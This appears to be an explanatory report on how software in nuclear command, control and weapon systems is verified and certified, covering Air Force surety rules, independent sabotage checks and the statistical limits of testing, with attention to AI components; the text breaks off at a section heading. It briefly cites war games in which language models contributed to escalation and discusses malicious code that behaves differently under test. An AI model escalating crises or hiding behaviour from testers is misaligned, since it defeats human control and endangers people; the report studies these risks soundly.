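# Verifying and Certifying the Software of AI-Enhanced and Autonomous Nuclear Weapons

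## Software in nuclear weapon systems and what it means to verify it

A nuclear weapon system consists of warheads, delivery vehicles, sensors, communications and people, and nearly all of it relies on software. Programs process the satellite and radar data that would warn of an attack, carry and authenticate a launch order, load a target into a missile and steer the missile to it. A fault in one of these programs could block a president's launch order or contribute to a launch that nobody ordered. Governments therefore examine the code before they allow it to be used in a weapon system. This was already difficult when engineers wrote every rule by hand, and it is harder with learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from trained numerical weights.

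Nuclear surety is the American term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, which together are meant to prevent accidental or unauthorized detonation or launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Most of the public evidence on both is American, and other states may define them differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) notes that in China NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, whereas the American term covers the whole infrastructure.

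### From the warning sensor to the warhead

Software does a different job in each of the six stages of firing a Minuteman III, the American land-based missile: warning, decision, message, launch control, guidance and warhead.

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes infrared satellites that detect a missile within minutes of liftoff and ground radars that track it in mid-flight. The data go to a warning system centred on the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, which is meant to integrate and collate them (Congressional Research Service, 2024). This is largely a job for software, which has to turn sensor returns into events and merge the events into one picture. Operators then confirm the automated displays by voice with the sensor sites, and the commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command judges whether the continent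 is under attack. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* also describes using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. This also offers some protection against software bugs, since the same fault is unlikely to occur in both the infrared and the radar processing.

An emergency conference conveys the assessment to the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use, and to the president's senior defence advisers. Software carries and displays the information at this stage, and the president decides. If the president decides to fire, the next task listed in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) is to send the forces an authenticated decision as an emergency action message.

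Authentication lets a crew tell a real order from a forged one. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* gives a simplified example. A commander and crew secretly agree that a genuine message is a three-digit number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337, and that even numbers stand for one order and odd numbers for another. Only 012, 349 and 686 qualify. A forger who knows the scheme but not the key has about a 1 in 337 chance of guessing a valid number. But a forger who has seen a genuine 012 can add 337 to change the order. In both cases the program that checks remainders would work as written, and the weakness would be in the scheme it implements.

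The message reaches a launch control centre, a crewed underground post. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) reports that each centre has primary control of about ten missiles, that a second centre monitors its commands, and that a centre can communicate with a whole squadron of fifty if others fail. The crew specifies a target and an execution order, either by choosing an option already in the missile's memory or by entering new data. The crew also needs a launch code from outside, and two officers must each turn a key. An airborne command post can launch the same missiles as a backup. Software at this stage handles the commands and passes them to the missile, where a guidance computer stores several targets and directs the flight.

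Warhead safety depends mostly on hardware. An electrical barrier isolates the firing circuits, and the gates in that barrier are called stronglinks. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes them as mechanical switches that stay safe even when damage destroys them. One stronglink opens only on a particular pattern of long and short pulses that represents human intent. A person has to enter that pattern, and the weapon is not allowed to store it. A second stronglink opens only after sensors such as accelerometers have registered the expected flight. Weaklinks are parts that are essential to detonation and fail early in a fire, so the weapon is disabled before its barriers fail. A bug in a launch centre therefore cannot simply set off a warhead in its silo. But the barriers are designed to let a proper order through, so they offer much less protection against faulty code that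 sends the proper signals in the proper sequence.

### The always/never requirement

American nuclear specialists summarize their requirements as "always/never", meaning that a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never launch or detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* treats the two requirements as separate engineering problems. Reliability concerns what must work, while safety concerns how things fail. Safety must hold in a crash or a fire, with or without human intervention.

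Preventing accidental detonation can also make a weapon less reliable. Every extra switch that blocks a stray signal is one more part that can fail and turn the weapon into a dud, and Weaver recounts that the Army resisted additional sensing switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason. The danger of accidental detonation was clear in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. The breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. Software involves the same trade-off, because a program strict enough to reject every doubtful message may also reject a real one.

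Four surety standards set out the "never" half as policy. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), the service's rulebook for nuclear code, restates them. Each requires "positive measures", meaning features or procedures whose specific purpose is protection:

1. Measures to keep weapons in accidents, and weapons that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield (the threshold is the equivalent of four pounds of TNT).
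2. Measures to prevent deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority. Prearming is the step that must precede final arming.
3. Measures to prevent the same acts from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones.
4. Measures to ensure the adequate security of the weapons.

None of the four contains a probability. The familiar numbers come from a March 1968 letter by Carl Walske, then chair of the Military Liaison Committee, which set requirements for nuclear weapon development. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes the letter, which allows a warhead at most a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating prematurely over its lifetime in normal conditions, and at most a one-in-a-million chance in each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions. The Department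 of Defense gives the same two figures as current design requirements for all US weapons. It also requires that, if the high explosive detonates at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Walske's letter settled both what the probability of an accidental explosion should measure and how large it could be. Before then, according to Weaver, agencies could not agree whether a stated probability was for one weapon or all of them, for a year or a lifetime, and whether it should include the chance of the accident itself. One early Pentagon study had proposed a limit of one accidental explosion in 125 years for atomic bombs.

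The criteria apply to the complete bomb or warhead, including its switches, barriers, wiring, explosives and any code, and they set no separate limit for the code. They also apply only before the weapon receives its enabling signals. If a fault in launch-control software sent a Minuteman a full and valid set of commands, the warhead could detonate and still have met its one-in-a-billion requirement, because the requirement would no longer have applied. The figure therefore does not estimate the chance of a mistaken launch, and it is not a suitable pass mark for an AI model in the command system.

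The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) prescribes two other studies for launches. One examines how people could deliberately launch a weapon without authority, and the other examines how a launch could happen by accident. Both cover the entire system, from support equipment to missile, and either may be qualitative. The manual states that neither kind of launch can be ruled out completely and calls for designers to make the possibility as small as they can.

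Even for the warhead, engineers do not get to one in a million by counting failures in tests. Wolfgang calls a system of that quality almost impossible to verify directly, since the test would consume tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the weapons programme would ever produce. Designers put two subsystems in series and aim for a failure probability of one in a thousand in each. The chance that both fail is the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B fails given that A has:

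P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If A and B fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If a shared cause makes B fail in one of every ten cases where A fails, the chance rises to one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the requirement. Anderson illustrates lost independence with a 2007 incident in which an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana after five separate checks had missed the error. If each check independently missed one error in ten, all five would miss only one in 100,000. But the handlers used an out-of-date schedule, and the people after them either did not look or did not look properly. The problem is acute in software because two copies of a program contain the same bugs.

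### Where AI could sit

In an AI-enhanced nuclear weapon system, a learned model informs or performs a function, but people still decide whether to launch. An autonomous system can navigate, select a target or launch without a further human decision, and these capabilities are very different. AI could have a role in maintenance and planning, warning analysis, advice to decision-makers, vehicle navigation, and launch.

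Accounts from 2026 differ on how far AI has entered nuclear weapon systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September, describes AI as already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. These accounts can both be right, because the Initiative lists functions, many of them shared with conventional forces, and does not identify a particular warning system or missile.

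Maintenance offers the most concrete evidence. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (August 2026) reports that the Air Force is looking for an AI agent to combine Minuteman III records from roughly 60 disconnected systems. The first phase covers controlled but unclassified data, and the notice to industry does not assign the agent any part in launching or operating missiles. The notice is a request for a product and does not show that one is in service. Closer to the command system, Scharre and Depp mention incorporating AI into NC3 cybersecurity. They also report that the Pentagon is adopting AI for military planning in general, but whether AI helps write the nuclear war plan is conjecture.

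*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technologies to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. Older automation already produced a dangerous error in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partially automated Oko system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles.

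AI's role in advising leaders is harder to determine. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. The 2022 US nuclear posture review listed "advanced decision support technology" among possible improvements to NC3, a phrase that could mean a language model or a better map display. Su and colleagues point out that any machine-learning system that advises leaders would have little to train on, because there have been very few nuclear crises. They also cite several studies and war games in which language models contributed to escalation, but these experiments do not show what governments have installed.

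Even less is publicly known about the use of AI in navigation. Su and colleagues list precision guidance as an area of "existing and potential use" of AI, which covers both deployed and hypothetical systems. Minuteman's use of stored targets requires no learned component. Claims that Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, steers using machine learning remain conjecture.

No nuclear-armed state has announced that a learned component can launch a nuclear weapon. American officials insist that the launch decision stays with people, and in November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed human control over it. But automation near the launch decision is older than modern AI. One example is Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the loss of the leadership. Because nuclear weapon systems are secret, the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that learned components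 are absent from any of the five places. That evidence is probably weakest for states that publish fewer procurement notices than the United States does.

### Two meanings of verification, and two of stability

Engineers and diplomats mean different things by verifying software. In engineering, verification shows by analysis, inspection, test or proof that software meets its specification, so it can be no better than that specification. Borja gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999 although its software had done what its specification required. The software mistook a disturbance during the descent for contact with the ground and shut off the engines.

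Treaty verification means judging whether another state complies with an agreement. An engineer verifying software normally has the source code, the design documents and a developer who is obliged to cooperate, while a foreign inspector has only what the other government is willing to show. The inspector must also ask whether the software shown is the software installed in the silo, and whether it will remain installed after the inspection.

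Stability also has two meanings. Stable software behaves predictably, so the same inputs and states give the same safe result, and faults lead to a safe state. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Su and colleagues' definition also requires that no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces.

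In peacetime, the United States aims its missiles at the open ocean so that one launched by accident would fall in the sea. Suppose engineers test the targeting software and find that it stores the ocean coordinates correctly, restores them after a fault, and changes them only on a valid command. The software passes engineering verification and its behaviour is predictable, but it cannot show that the United States is keeping a promise not to target Russia. Borja quotes a critic who says that switching back to wartime targets is "like changing television channels". A Russian inspector who somehow read the ocean coordinates out of every guidance computer would not know where the missiles pointed five minutes later. The software also does little for strategic stability, because a Russian planner in a crisis would have to assume that all 400 missiles could be aimed at Russia within moments.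 The better the retargeting software works, the more justified that assumption is.

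## The surety engineers' answer: certify code by restricting what it may do

American engineers who check their own country's nuclear weapons have access that a foreign inspector would lack. The fullest public account of how they use it is the Department of the Air Force's software manual, DAFMAN 91-119, issued in March 2020 and amended in August 2022. The basic idea is to keep the dangerous part of the software small and simple enough for people to read in full. An organisation that does not answer to the developer then reads it, tests it and looks for sabotage.

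The manual's definition of software includes ordinary programs, scripts, configuration files, data files and the logic that engineers write into programmable chips. The rules apply when any of these handles data for targeting, prearming, arming, launching, releasing, authorising or monitoring a nuclear weapon, or for making one safe. A branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which rules apply to a particular program. If a program office cannot meet one of them, it must obtain a formal deviation. The manual uses "shall" for binding requirements and "should" for guidance, and some of its most important provisions use "should".

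### Following a signal from the crew to the weapon

The rules focus on critical signals, actions or messages that help ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe. The manual lists seven kinds. "Authorize" is the entry of a code that unlocks the weapon. "Prearm", "arm", "launch" and "release" are further steps towards its use, and "navigation validation" confirms the target location before the fuze can work. The safing command returns the weapon to a state in which it cannot detonate.

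Every signal that readies a weapon has to begin with "human intent", meaning a deliberate act by an authorised person, and it ends with a change in the weapon system, such as the ignition of a rocket motor. The program office must trace the whole path between the two, listing each component along it, what that component could do to the signal, and what protects the signal from it. Engineers are looking for ways that software could generate a signal nobody intended or fail to deliver a safing command.

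The manual classes the loss of a crew's valid launch command by the software as a reliability failure, not a safety failure, but it does count losing a message that withdraws the crew's consent as a safety failure. The rules therefore mainly serve the "never" half of the always/never requirement. The manual asserts that none of them will make a weapon less reliable, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes the software stop every critical signal when it detects a fault it cannot recover from.

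Tracing the path also shows which components engineers can worry about less. For example, three devices might sit between a cockpit switch and a bomb. The first reads the switch, creates a prearm message and encrypts it. The second converts the message from one digital format to another. The third decrypts it, checks that it is genuine and passes it on. A fault in the converter might garble the message, but the converter has no key, so it cannot forge a prearm message or turn a different message into one. The third device would reject any message the converter had altered. The manual cites a similar converter as a component with no safety impact on the signal.

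A component has such an impact if its design lets it interpret the signal, or if it could change the signal in a way that wrongly activates the weapon or keeps it from returning to a safe state. The second condition does not apply if the receiver can check the signal's integrity, validity and source. But encryption cannot stop a converter from losing a safing command. That may be why software written specially for a weapon system still gets an independent check even when it only passes critical signals along.

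Sharing memory with a critical program can bring an unrelated program under the strictest scrutiny. For example, if a cabin lighting program shares memory with the program that sends the prearm message, a bug in the lighting program could overwrite the other program's data, so the manual treats both as dangerous. Designers can avoid this by running the two on separate processors or by using an operating system that strictly divides the memory between them. Separate cores on one chip are generally not enough, because cores usually share memory.

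### Three levels of checking

The strictest check is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), followed by the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE). The lightest is regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after an update to check whether the update broke anything.

| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical software | Code that starts, can alter or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with code that can affect one | Code that passes on targeting data, supplies navigation data or tests weapon components | Updated code that does not affect critical signals itself but connects to code that does |
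| Who checks | An independent organisation | An independent organisation | Usually the developer |
| What they look for | Errors, unintended actions and sabotage | Failures to meet the safety requirements | Harm that the update does to critical signals |
| Whose tests | The checkers write their own tests for sabotage and unintended actions | The checkers may reuse the developer's | The developer's |

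Navigation shows how the levels fit together. A component that supplies navigation data normally needs an NSATE. It can go without one if the weapon combines at least two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an inertial system and radar, because each source is then less critical. However, the program that merges the two sources would most likely need an NSCCA, since a fault there could corrupt the result even when both sensors are right.

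For both NSCCA and NSATE, the checkers must be independent of the developer in management, funding and technical work, and cannot belong to the same company. One government organisation can check another's software only if their chains of command do not meet below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. The developer may not hire a former checker onto the same development programme for three years or the length of the latest software release cycle, whichever is longer. The former checker can take a different job at the company.

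Many of these rules stop the developer from finding out how the checkers work. Checkers sign nondisclosure agreements and may not share their plans, methods or tool settings. Even the fault reports sent to the developer should leave out anything that would reveal which test found the fault. This probably makes some faults slower to fix, but a developer who knew the tests could, even unintentionally, write code that passes them and misbehaves elsewhere.

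NSATE evaluators assume that any fault is an honest mistake, whereas an NSCCA team must also consider whether somebody put it there on purpose. The team must show that the software performs its authorised functions when it receives authorisation, "and nothing else". This is much harder than checking that a program does what it should, because no specification could list every forbidden action. To protect itself from sabotage, the team keeps the code, tools and tests in a record system where nobody can later deny having made a change, and it must report any apparent sabotage directly to the Safety Center.

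### Rebuilding the program from its source

Reading the source code achieves little if the weapon runs different code. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into an executable, the ones and zeros that the processor runs. Someone could secretly add an instruction to the executable without changing the source.

Both independent checks should therefore end with a rebuild. The checkers get the compiler and as many of the other tools as they can from the original suppliers, and take from the developer only what they need to reproduce its set-up. They compile the source code they have examined and compare the result, bit for bit, with the executable the developer delivered, which would reveal an extra instruction. The comparison would miss a compiler corrupted before either team acquired it, so developers also have to buy such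 tools in ways that hide from the seller what the tools are for.

The checkers also run the finished software, either on hardware equivalent to the weapon's or on a simulation shown to be equivalent. According to the manual, analysis and inspection are enough to check most of its rules, but running a program is more likely to reveal odd behaviour, particularly in a complex system. The Air Force may put only the certified configuration into service, and the manual suggests another bit-for-bit comparison as a way to prove that the software in service matches it.

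### Code that people can read and that stays the same

All source code should be readable and easy to audit, even if another program generated it. Trained numerical weights obviously make that rule hard to meet. Readability matters most for finding sabotage. Suppose a programmer adds a line that sends a prearm message whenever a clock, a temperature reading and a serial number each take a particular value. Random testing would almost certainly miss that combination, but someone reading the code could see the line and question it.

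Several smaller rules make the code easier to read. New software should be written in Ada, C or C++, and developers need special approval to use assembly language, which is closer to raw machine instructions. The code may not contain global variables, which are values that any part of a program can change. If one were wrong, the checkers would have to suspect the entire program. Unused code is also forbidden, and the lowest-level components that send a critical signal must have no other purpose.

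Some other rules make sure that the program in the weapon remains the one that the checkers examined:

- **No self-modification.** A program must not be able to change its own instructions or those of another program. Otherwise, the certified version might no longer exist a second after the program started. Memory settings help to enforce this. The processor can run the instructions but not overwrite them, and it can overwrite the data but not run it.
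- **No just-in-time compilation.** Web browsers and many modern languages translate parts of a program into machine instructions while it is running. The result can vary from one run to the next, so the checkers would have no single executable to compare.
- **A fixed memory map.** The program must occupy the same layout in memory each time it starts. Ordinary computers often shuffle this layout to frustrate attackers. The Air Force appears to give up that defence in return for repeatable behaviour.

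The limit on random execution forbids any technique that makes the order of operations unpredictable, but only in software that cancels a critical signal or issues a safing command. That software has to meet its deadline even when the processor is at its busiest, and engineers cannot easily calculate the worst-case timing if the order of operations keeps changing. The ban does not cover software that can only send a launch signal, because the speed of that signal is not a safety concern under the manual. However, the developer's coding standards must require deterministic execution more generally, and launch code still has to meet those standards.

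### Encoding a command so that a fault cannot change it

Radiation or a failing memory chip can turn a 1 into a 0. If a program stored "safe" as 0 and "prearm" as 1, a single flipped bit would change one into the other. The manual requires patterns that differ in many places, and the number of places in which two patterns differ is called their Hamming distance. Here is a toy example with eight bits:

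| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prearm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The patterns 01101001 and 10100101 differ in four bits. One flip can turn the safe pattern into any of 8 others, and two flips can turn it into any of 28. None of those 36 patterns means "prearm", so the software can reject them all as errors. This meets the manual's requirement that two flipped bits never turn one valid value into another.

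Turning "safe" into "prearm" would take four bit flips in exactly the right places. If each bit had an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the chance of those four flips would be about (10⁻⁶)⁴, or 10⁻²⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ for the one-bit code. But as with the two safety subsystems in a warhead, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. A bug that overwrote the whole byte with random data would produce the prearm pattern once in 256 times. With a 32-bit pattern, the chance falls to about one in 4.3 billion, and the manual lets designers read two 32-bit values together as if they were one.

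The manual also rules out patterns made up entirely of ones or entirely of zeros, presumably because failed or blank memory often looks like that. One valid pattern also should not be the exact opposite of another. In the example, 01101001 should not be paired with 10010110, even though they seem the safest pair because they differ in all eight bits. The manual does not explain this restriction, but a single fault that inverted every bit would turn one command into the other.

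The manual also suggests that each function that handles a command should perform a calculation on its value, so that the final value is evidence of the route the command took. Suppose a command starts as 37, the first function doubles it and the second adds 5. The last function acts only if it receives 79. If a fault skipped the first function, the value would be 42, and if it skipped the second, it would be 74, so the command would fail in both cases.

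Careful encoding offers no protection against a program that deliberately writes the prearm pattern, which opens a warhead's stronglink. The software therefore must not hold that pattern in a directly usable form, and it may assemble the pattern only after an operator acts. After sending the signal, it must overwrite every copy in memory. It also must not guess how to repair a damaged prearm signal or authorisation code, although it may use standard mathematical error correction.

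### Two acts to proceed and one to stop

The software must receive two distinct human affirmations, through controls that nobody can operate by accident, before it sends the final signal to launch or release a weapon. Prearming meets this requirement when combined with authorisation or followed by the launch or release command. An unlock code does not count if the crew entered it before the nuclear mission began.

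The software may send the last, irreversible signal automatically if people have already taken the required steps. For example, a crew could prearm and authorise a weapon and let a program choose when to release it. The rule requires people to act twice during the sequence, but neither act has to be the final step before launch or release. The companion manual for hardware (Department of the Air Force, 2023) adds a stricter condition for the period before authorised nuclear actions begin, when no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts may be enough to authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon.

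The crew can withdraw consent with a single action. The software must then cancel the earlier signals and return to its previous state, which it can do at any point until launch or release. It must also treat an unrecoverable failure as a withdrawal of consent. Starting the sequence takes an extra step so that it is harder to do by mistake, but requiring one to withdraw consent would only delay a crew that had decided to stop.

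Designers should also avoid any system that goes ahead unless a person stops it. The manual's example is a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator activates a switch. Such a design treats a crew's inaction as consent, even though the crew might be dead, distracted or cut off.

The manual illustrates the opposite principle with a small "keep alive" device, which sits between the main processor and the parts that ready the weapon. The processor sends it a regular message that all is well. If the messages stop for a set length of time, the device switches off all critical functions. Suppose a message arrives every tenth of a second and the device waits for half a second. If the processor freezes just after the crew consents to prearm, the crew cannot withdraw that consent through the frozen program, but the device will cancel it within half a second.

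The device is a simple timer with only one function, so engineers can examine it far more thoroughly than an operating system with its drivers and scheduling. That leaves them less to prove about the complicated parts. But a processor could malfunction and still send the messages on time, so the manual keeps its other monitoring requirements in force. It recommends the device for prearming and authorisation, which the system can still reverse. The device would be of no use once a missile had left its silo.

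### The unfinished rewrite

DAFMAN 91-119 does not mention AI, and a replacement is overdue. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government spent three days rewriting it, and that the Air Force expected to publish the new edition later in 2025. A photograph by Catanach (2025), in *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write*, shows a software surety engineer presenting changes to section 4.3.1.2 in Albuquerque on 4 June 2025. The existing edition has no paragraph with that number, so the draft may have reorganised the chapter on verification.

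No new edition appears to be public. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2020 manual with its 2022 changes. Segura cites emerging technology and cyber requirements as reasons for the update but does not mention AI. The stated aims include giving weapons programmes more flexibility, and Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the Weapons Safety Division, said his team would help them comply "without slowing you down". This could mean clearer guidance or weaker rules, and no published draft shows which.

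The policies above the manual have changed slightly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) rewrote the fourth surety standard, on security, to cover unauthorized access or actions "by physical or digital means". The change takes effect only after the armed services have revised their own rules, and DAFMAN 91-119 still has the old wording. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), which renewed the service's general policy in January, contains no specific provisions on software or AI. For now, anyone certifying a learned component for an Air Force nuclear weapon would have to use rules that were not written for such components.

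### What the approach achieves and what it leaves out

The best argument for these rules is that they require the most careful work where a mistake would matter most. A team can read a small, single-purpose program line by line, but not all the software on a bomber. Strict separation also lets developers keep changing the rest of the software. Many companies now release updates as soon as their automated tests pass, a practice called continuous delivery. The Air Force forbids this for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent checkers. Other software on the same system can use continuous delivery if information flows only outwards from the critical part. For example, a maintenance display that receives the weapon's status could be updated every week, as long as it had no way to send anything back.

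The rules are also meant to guard against sabotage. Ordinary quality control assumes that programmers are trying to get things right, so it gives little protection against someone who knows the tests and wants to defeat them. Under the Air Force's system, a saboteur would have to hide a harmful function from independent reviewers who are looking for one, use secret methods and rebuild the program themselves. The manual points out that American and European aviation regulators also use independent checking, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires it for safety-critical software in power plants.

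One drawback is that certification applies only to a fixed configuration. If engineers move a nuclear critical program to a different processor or rebuild it with a different compiler, it should go through an NSCCA again, even if the source code is unchanged. They also cannot get components certified separately, because two components that are each safe might be unsafe together. A program office that found a security flaw would have to submit a complete new release to fix it. These requirements are reasonable for a program that sends a prearm signal and changes once in several years, but they would be a serious obstacle for software that needs frequent updates to stay accurate.

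The manual also covers only the Air Force's part of the arsenal and does not bind the Navy, which operates the ballistic missile submarines. The National Security Agency certifies its own codes, keys and algorithms, and the Department of Energy certifies the software in the equipment it supplies, including the warhead. When Air Force software receives data from another agency's equipment, it has to check that data down to the individual bit, even if the other agency has certified the equipment.

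The Department of Energy renewed its own rules in August 2026. *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires officials and contractors to protect the supply chain and to assess whether anyone has subverted or corrupted weapon systems or their code. Its companion order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), uses the term "digital assurance" for measures that make digital components work as required and protect them from subversion. Both orders address sabotage, as the Air Force does, but they set out goals and responsibilities, leave much of the detail to other directives, and contain nothing like the Air Force's coding rules.

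For AI, the more important gap comes before the first critical signal. The manual covers the path from a human decision to the weapon, but not the software that helped the person decide. Its list of covered functions leaves out attack warning, and it exempts aircraft mission planning software on the grounds that an operator shows human intent by entering the targeting data. If an AI planning tool produced the wrong coordinates and a crew member entered them without noticing the error, every certified program could work perfectly and still send the weapon to the wrong place.

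Outsiders also cannot judge how well the system works in practice, because verification reports go to the Safety Center and none appears to be public. They do not know how many faults the checkers find or how many deviations the Air Force grants. The manual is good evidence of what the Air Force requires but much weaker evidence of how safe the resulting software is.

The Department of the Air Force's hardware manual sets a maximum probability of failure for the missile system as a whole. The chance that faults cause an inadvertent programmed launch must be below one in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime, in normal conditions. For a force of 400 missiles, that comes to about one in 2.5 billion. DAFMAN 91-119, which contains the software rules, sets no such maximum for the code and offers no way to calculate whether a program is good enough to meet one. A team could find no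 violation of any rule, rebuild the executable and match every bit, and still not know whether the chance of a dangerous fault was one in a trillion or one in a thousand.

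## The case that testing cannot certify software for nuclear weapons

Testers can estimate how often a program fails by running it many times and counting the failures, which works well enough for a web browser. Sceptics argue that no amount of such testing could establish the reliability that nuclear weapons require. Their argument concerns ordinary code written by people, and much of it dates from the mid-1980s, when the United States was planning a computer-controlled defence against Soviet missiles.

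### Why one passed test says little about the next

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative. The eight essays he sent with his resignation were published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. If a bridge safely carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will also carry 15, because a small change in load causes a small change in stress. In software, a small change in input can cause a large change in output. For example, a program that stores a number in 16 bits may handle 32,767 correctly but turn 32,768 into a large negative number.

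Computer chips also jump between separate states, but engineers build them from many copies of small circuits and can test one circuit completely. Programs rarely have this repetition. Testers also cannot try every input. Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, gives the example of a program with four 32-bit variables, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 10²⁸ years.

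### How many trials it would take

Testers can take a random sample of inputs instead. Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of a dangerous failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the true figure is below p, testers need so many clean trials that a program with failure probability p would complete them all at most 1% of the time:

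(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, gives:

n ≥ 4.6/p (approximately)

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 77 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 13 hours |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 53 days |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 146 years |
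| 1 in a trillion | 4.6 trillion | 146,000 years |

The last two rows match American limits for the accidental detonation of a warhead and for a missile launch caused by faults. Both limits cover a weapon's whole lifetime, so a literal trial would last decades rather than one second.

Testers who see a single failure need more trials, about 6.6/p, to support the same claim. If engineers then fix the bug, they have a new program with no test record. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, quotes an estimate that 20% to 50% of fixes introduce a new error.

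Two papers from 1993 give the classic statements of this limit. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that must fail less than once in ten million hours. Showing with 99% confidence that a program meets this target would take more than 5,000 years of failure-free running on one machine. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and a vote among their outputs decides the result. This works only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could show that they do at such low failure rates.

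Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if engineers know nothing else about a program, one that has run for ten years without a failure has only about an even chance of running another ten without one.

Running enough trials is more feasible for a small program that handles one message at a time. A thousand computers could run 4.6 billion one-second trials in about 53 days. But the trials would use simulated messages, and the result would apply to real use only if those messages resembled real ones.

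### Testing for a crisis that has not happened

Suppose a program never fails in peacetime but fails on one in ten of the messages it would receive in a nuclear crisis. If only one test message in a billion is a crisis message, then 4.6 billion trials will include about five of them. The program would have a better than even chance of passing every trial, but would fail almost at once in a crisis.

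Parnas thought this problem was fatal for missile defence. He describes programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to repair software, and argues that programs become reliable only through such repairs. A missile defence would first be used under realistic conditions in a nuclear war, which would be over before anybody could fix the software. Borning extended the argument to warning and command systems. As far as the public knew, the United States and the Soviet Union had never tested theirs with both sides on high alert, and NORAD, the command that runs the American warning system, had never convened its highest-level emergency conference.

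Physical testing has similar gaps. The Department of Defense acknowledged in 1996 that it had not extensively tested how combinations of credible abnormal conditions affect a weapon. Epifanovskaya, who used to work in the weapons complex, adds that most test weapons differ from real ones because engineers remove the nuclear explosive and rewire the inside to fit sensors. A few test weapons keep the original layout, but they return no data on how the warhead performed.

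That difference would matter most if someone planted malicious code. The WannaCry virus of 2017 checked whether it was running on a test machine and did nothing if it was. Code in a weapon could likewise check for the altered wiring. Epifanovskaya therefore recommends building the sensors permanently into every weapon, so that test and wartime versions are the same.

These objections are stronger for some programs than for others. Planners expected the missile defence to need 6 to 10 million lines of code, and it would have had to recognise warheads and decoys that nobody had seen before. Launch commands are much more predictable. Borja reports that the Air Force runs simulated launches on missiles in their silos, which exercise the launch electronics up to the point of ignition. These tests are fairly close to real use, at least for the electronics. Attack warning has no equivalent test,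 because nobody can supply the sensors with a real attack.

### A program can match its specification and still be wrong

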